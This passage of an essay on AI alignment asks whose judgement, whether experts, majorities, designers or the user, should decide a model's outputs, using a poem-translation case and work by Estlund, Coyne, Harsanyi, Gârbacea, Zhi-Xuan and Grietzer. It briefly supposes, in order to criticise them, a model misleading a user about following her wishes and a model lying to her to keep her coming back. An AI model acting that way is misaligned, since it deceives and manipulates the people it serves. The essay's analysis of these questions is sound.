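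Estlund sees the appeal of the opposite view. He says elsewhere that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to make it happen. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that his question is serious because a boss can sometimes answer it satisfactorily. His condition, which Caplan quotes in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), is that the claim of expertise must be generally acceptable, though not necessarily to crazy people. Rule by economists or college graduates fails this condition because reasonable citizens could doubt that either group knows best.

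Caplan answers that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he notes that majorities boss people too, for example when they impose a tariff on consumers. Similarly, a company that gave everyone A because of the 57 to 43 vote would be overriding 43 people, and the 57 have no special knowledge to justify it. Estlund's objection to experts therefore doesn't show that the majority should decide.

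Estlund is writing about laws, which people can't decline. The woman can ask for another version, so a model that sent her B with a short explanation would hardly be ruling her. His objection is stronger if the model sends B while letting her think it has followed her wishes, or if a few companies' defaults determine most of what people read.

It also has less force when the expert helps a person get what that person already wants. The parent of the feverish child wants a safe dose, so a model that follows the doctors on dosage serves the parent's aim. If the woman had asked for a faithful translation, the model could rely on the translators to judge which version met her request, even though she couldn't check. In both cases the company can act on expert values without claiming authority over anyone. But it would need the woman's agreement to act on a value she would care about only after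 years of translating, and she has asked only for something to read on the train.

She may also have good reason to trust some experts and not others. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directions are worth following only if people can tell what the expert requires more reliably than they can judge the matter for themselves. It adds that in a diverse society, people may have reason to follow different experts, or none. A company could therefore let readers choose which critic or school of translation the model follows.

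### Evidence or a say

A company that collects ratings has to decide what they are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about either a fact or what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide. The table applies this scheme to the poem.

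| What the company wants to settle | What a rating counts as | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which translation fits the company's style | A stand-in for the designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | As noise |
| Which translation is more faithful | Evidence of a fact | Experienced translators who know both languages | As a sign that someone may be mistaken |
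| Which translation the public likes | Evidence of public taste | A representative sample | As part of the answer, so keep the percentages |
| Which translation everyone gets by default | A say in the decision | A random, representative group | As normal, and in need of a fair rule to settle it |

An instruction to pick "the better translation" could mean any of these, so different raters would answer different questions. Coyne calls this fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some of the gap between lay and expert ratings may come from unclear instructions.

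InstructGPT belongs in the first row. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The ratings were therefore meant to reproduce the researchers' standard, however many people supplied them. For an early assistant, Anthropic let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" mostly as they saw fit. Coyne reads this as treating their ratings as evidence.

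Coyne treats the correct dose of a medicine as a matter of fact. On tone, Coyne gives designers the main say because the product is theirs and no fact settles whether it should sound excited or neutral. Literary merit is harder to classify. Coyne says the company shouldn't treat ratings as evidence of the right answer where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question. So if Hume is right about taste, the translators' preference for B is evidence that B is the better poem, and otherwise it is evidence only of what translators like.

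The company can partly avoid this dispute by asking narrower questions. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings of each quality from people suited to judge it. Translators can report whether B keeps the double meaning, and lay readers can report whether they enjoyed B. Someone must still decide how much each quality should count, and Coyne suggests asking again whether that decision calls for the designers' judgement, evidence or a vote. When the only person affected is a woman on a train, it seems that she should decide.

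### Counting everyone who is affected

A company sometimes has to choose one default for everybody, because it knows nothing yet about a new user. Pooling then has the attraction that everyone who will live with the default has an equal influence on it and nobody has to prove any expertise. The economist John Harsanyi also gave a mathematical argument for pooling, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before criticising it. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function $U_i$ can represent them, and that the system's preferences obey them too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. Then the system's utility for an outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of theirs:

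$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued for equal weights because a decision-maker equally likely to turn out to be any of these people should care about them all equally.

The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, and that condition fails where expertise matters. The translators and many of the lay readers disagree about B partly because they believe different things about what its words convey. Even if people agreed on the facts, their ratings might not record the preferences Harsanyi had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but the fact that they would enjoy the model is poor evidence about whether a company should build it.

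For the woman's own poem, other people's preferences are useful mainly for predicting hers. Most lay readers chose A, so A is a sensible guess until the model learns something about her.

### Learning what each person likes

With enough information about her, the model could do better than guess. Gârbacea argues that personalisation can help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. The woman gets A, and a translator who asks for the same poem gets B. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. The claim that nobody is made worse off is most convincing for private choices like this one. It would be much less convincing for a translation in a school anthology, because all the pupils have to read the same text.

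Gârbacea would let users adjust things like style and tone, but would keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Under that rule, the model could send A to the woman but couldn't tell her that it preserves everything in the original. The parent could choose a warmer answer but not one that recommends a higher dose.

The main difficulty is that a model can serve someone's present taste so well that the taste never develops. If it sends her only rhymed poems because she liked the first three, her response to the thousandth won't show whether she would now enjoy B. She would miss the greater rewards Levinson describes without knowing it. Gârbacea calls this risk value lock-in. Proposed safeguards include showing people a range of views and respecting their preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish not to stay in a bubble.

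Pooling can also narrow people's outlook. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. A personal model that occasionally offered the woman something unlike her usual choices would probably improve her taste more than a model that gave everyone A.

### Asking what the system is for

How often a model should surprise a user depends on what she is using it for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and they think current training already works this way to some extent. A rater who scores how well an answer follows instructions is judging its quality as an answer, not reporting a personal wish, and the company uses many such judgements to teach the model a standard. On this view, preferences are information about the standard and have no authority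 of their own.

Zhi-Xuan's team describes a good general assistant as one that doesn't claim to be certain of what a person wants, and doesn't carry a preference from one setting into another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without trying to optimise their life. It doesn't manipulate people, and it leaves room for their values to change, including through deliberate effort such as practising an art to appreciate it better.

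Such an assistant could send the woman A, mention in one sentence that A loses a double meaning, and offer her B. She could read that in a few seconds and would be free to ignore it. A tool for a literary publisher should probably produce B, and a tutor on a translation course should show both versions and ask the student to find the difference. The model's role explains why it should treat the same two poems differently in each case, which neither a vote nor a profile of the user's taste explains very well.

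It is hard to decide who should define the system's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards, but those people may want different things. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may be trained to stress care of the whole person and physicians to stress diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference. Li also warns that participation may work best for groups that already have the means to organise, and so increase existing inequalities.

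Lay people need less expertise to negotiate standards than to compare poems. Someone who can't tell whether a translation is faithful can still sensibly agree that a publisher's tool should translate faithfully and that people who know both languages should check its work. This agreement would also help meet Estlund's condition, because the people affected would have accepted the translators' role in advance.

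### Taking the side of a practice

Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, that both people and AI systems should guide their actions by practices instead of goals. His account partly resembles MacIntyre's. He describes a practice as a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which good work tends to produce the conditions for more good work. One of his examples comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that mathematics that is good in one way, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways.

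Grietzer sums up how such agents act as "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians advance mathematics by doing it well, and people who care about honesty spread it by honest means. His suggested rule for valuing some quality $x$, such as honesty, gives an action $a$ the score

$$f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{later } x \mid a]\big)$$

The function $f$ rewards honesty in the act itself, and $g$ rewards the honesty the agent can expect to show later as a result. Both have upper limits, and the limit on $g$ is lower.

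Suppose $f$ can reach 10 and $g$ only 3. The model could falsely tell the woman that educated people despise rhymed translations, so that she keeps coming back for advice, which it would then give honestly. The lie might score 2 for the present and 3 for later, a total of 5. A frank remark about what A leaves out might score 9 and 1, a total of 10. The lie could never score more than 3 for the honest conversations it led to, however many there were.

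This is the best argument for Grietzer's approach. A model that treated good translation as an outcome to maximise might try to change the woman's taste by any means that worked. One that promoted good translation only by translating well would offer her a good translation of the poem and let her form her own opinion. Grietzer thinks science depends on similar restraint, because scientists mostly try to influence their field by submitting research rather than by bribery or propaganda.

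The approach helps less with people outside the practice. It can explain why B is the better translation, but the woman hasn't joined the practice of translation and may not want to. Grietzer recognises a version of this problem in "support practices", such as couples therapy, which help a practice from outside. He asks what would stop an AI therapist from harming everyone else to help one couple, and answers that virtues like kindness and honesty must govern every practice. Those virtues would stop the model from deceiving the woman, but they don't determine which poem to send, since either could be a kind and honest choice.

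### When experts serve their guild

All four approaches rely on experts at some point, if only to tell the model what A leaves out, and experts have interests of their own. If a professional association certified the company's poetry raters, its members might sincerely come to prefer translations full of allusions that only trained readers can assess, which would also increase the demand for trained readers. The psychiatrist who cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help may have been using excellent clinical judgement, but that priority also brings psychiatrists patients, and no one can tell from the ratings how much clinical judgement and self-interest each contributed.

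Grietzer thinks a healthy practice produces more of the same practice as well as goods that people can recognise one at a time, such as clear explanations and strong theorems. This suggests a test. For translation, a company could check whether the versions that certified raters favour also help later translators with similar lines, or bring new readers to the original poet. If the versions earn only the approval of other certified raters, the standard may mainly serve the guild. But like Hume's test of time, this test is slow and a guild can influence the result. Grietzer also notes that some bad forms of a practice also spread effectively.

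A quicker test would use cases where the experts' interests conflict with the user's. The company could show doctors pairs of replies about a mild cold that differ only in whether they recommend a paid appointment. If the doctors kept preferring the recommendation even when independent evidence showed that an appointment wouldn't help, their ratings would reflect something besides the patient's health, perhaps income or fear of blame. The company could then compare their choices with those of retired doctors, who no longer benefit from attracting patients.

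The company also needs oversight because it chooses the experts. It could hire prize-winning translators, drop those who disagreed with its designers, and still advertise that experts had judged its poems. Coyne warns that such misdescription can become "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility for harm seems to pass to the raters while the designers keep control. If the company published how many experts it had dropped and why, outsiders could see how much of the standard came from the translators.
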